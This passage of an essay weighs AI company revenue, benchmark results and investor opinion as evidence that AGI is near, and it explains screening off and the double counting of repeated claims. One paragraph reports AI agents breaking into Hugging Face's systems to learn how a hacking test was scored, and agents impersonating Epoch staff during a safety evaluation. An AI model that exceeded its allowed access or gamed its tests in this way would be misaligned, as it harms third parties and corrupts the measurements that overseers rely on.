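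So either the growth will stop or AI will transform the economy. We can't determine which from the calculation, but very fast growth in a company's revenue has always stopped before, and Anthropic's had already slowed by the third quarter. To use the trend as evidence for AGI, a forecaster needs a separate reason to think the trend will continue. The most obvious reason would be that AGI is coming, but that is what the trend was supposed to prove.

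The other side can reasonably reply that the trend need not continue forever, because high enough revenue would itself be evidence. If AI companies earned a large part of what the world now pays its office workers, it would be hard to argue that they sold only narrow tools. But they are far from earning that much. The latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI total about $131 billion, or 0.1% of world output. Google earns more than that from advertising alone, so revenue of this size is not in itself a sign that a company's product is close to human intelligence.

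AI companies' present revenue is strong evidence that AI systems can do useful work, since the companies would be very unlikely to earn it otherwise, but it is weak evidence that AGI is near. Good programming assistants could earn as much whether or not AGI was near.

### What is left to learn once the tests are known

Suppose someone has studied the ECI and METR's results and puts the probability that AI is improving fast at 90%. They then learn that most investors agree. If the investors formed their view from the same results, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 90%. If the investors also had private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability rises only to 95%.

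The same private evidence matters more for questions that published tests don't settle. If this person is 60% confident after seeing the tests that AI will keep improving as fast over the next three years, private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises that confidence to 75%.

Most investors probably do not have such evidence. Stocks fell sharply over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but anyone had been able to test the model for a week by then, so in that case prices lagged behind the public evidence.

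Executives at the laboratories have private evidence, and the contracts they sign give some indication of how they interpret it. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030. That is roughly $108 billion a year, compared with a run rate of $81 billion. OpenAI's commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade come to about $180 billion a year, or nearly four times its run rate. Both companies must expect to grow, and OpenAI must expect to grow a lot. The executives may privately expect AGI, but ordinary commercial success would be enough to pay for these commitments.

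### When the tests are wrong

Screening off works only if the tests measure what they are meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified, once the best-known test of programming ability, has 500 problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would make their scores too high. Because the two faults bias scores in opposite directions, nobody could tell from a score alone whether it overstated a model's ability.

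A different problem for METR is that its tasks are no longer hard enough for the best models. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" could describe a model with a horizon of 17 hours or 60. The ECI could reach a similar limit. Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so it couldn't rate a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark until someone wrote harder ones.

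Models can also cheat on tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. In October, during another organisation's safety evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. A model that gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test has shown a real and rather worrying ability, but not the ability the test was meant to measure.

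Even a sound test leaves out things that customers care about, such as speed. OpenAI reported that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The score rose by about seven points, but the number of tasks completed per hour roughly doubled, from 0.53 to 1.09. A customer paying for finished work would notice this improvement, but the ECI would capture little of it because it uses only scores.

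A single number also doesn't show which kinds of ability have improved. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guess on difficult science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. Epoch AI calls its work an early attempt, and notes that its method for detecting an acceleration looks for one sudden change of pace, although a real acceleration might be gradual.

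Money and opinion can provide useful evidence in all these cases. If SWE-bench scores are unreliable, it helps to know whether software companies keep paying for AI programming tools. If METR can't measure the longest tasks, the judgement of people who give AI such tasks every day becomes more valuable, though METR's trial found that programmers can be wrong about how much AI helps them. But this evidence can fill a gap in the tests only if it comes from people's own use of the systems. An investment based on the faulty SWE-bench scores reflects the same error, so it is not independent evidence.

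### One claim, counted three times

Investors may buy shares and experts may change their forecasts in response to the same laboratory announcement. Journalists may then report the announcement, the investment and the new forecasts as three signs that AI is advancing. Each group also reads about the others, so within days there seem to be several reasons to believe the laboratory, even though nobody may have checked its claims.

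For example, Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative effect of $22.5 trillion on the world economy through 2031, and adds that this is probably too low. The newspaper Mint then repeated the number in an article about the prospectus. Someone who read IDC's research, the prospectus and the article would have seen the same estimate three times.

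Bad news spreads in the same way. The Hindustan Times repeated The Wall Street Journal's report about OpenAI's revenue, and Forlini summarised it for Fortune. Nvidia's shares fell 8% that Friday and CoreWeave's fell 12%, partly because of the report and partly because of a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive. The extra articles and the fall in prices did not confirm that OpenAI had stopped growing, because the articles relied on the Journal's unnamed sources, and many of the traders presumably did too.

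Counting repeated claims as independent evidence can lead to a large error. For example, a laboratory might make a claim with a likelihood ratio of 3, which investors, experts and journalists all accept. Someone who treats their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by 27, which raises a probability of 50% to 96%. If all three only repeated the laboratory's claim, the correct probability is 75%. If each also did a little independent checking, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, it is 84%.

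One way to identify independent evidence is to ask whether its source could have discovered that the claim was false. A customer deciding whether to renew a contract could have, as could Epoch when it gave the leading models its own work to do, but a newspaper that reprints a press release could not. Anthropic's filing provided such a check on the press by giving investors official figures to compare with what Reuters had reported from unnamed sources, and it confirmed those reports. Friar's figure for OpenAI, by contrast, was about $20 billion below the one Mills's sources had given.
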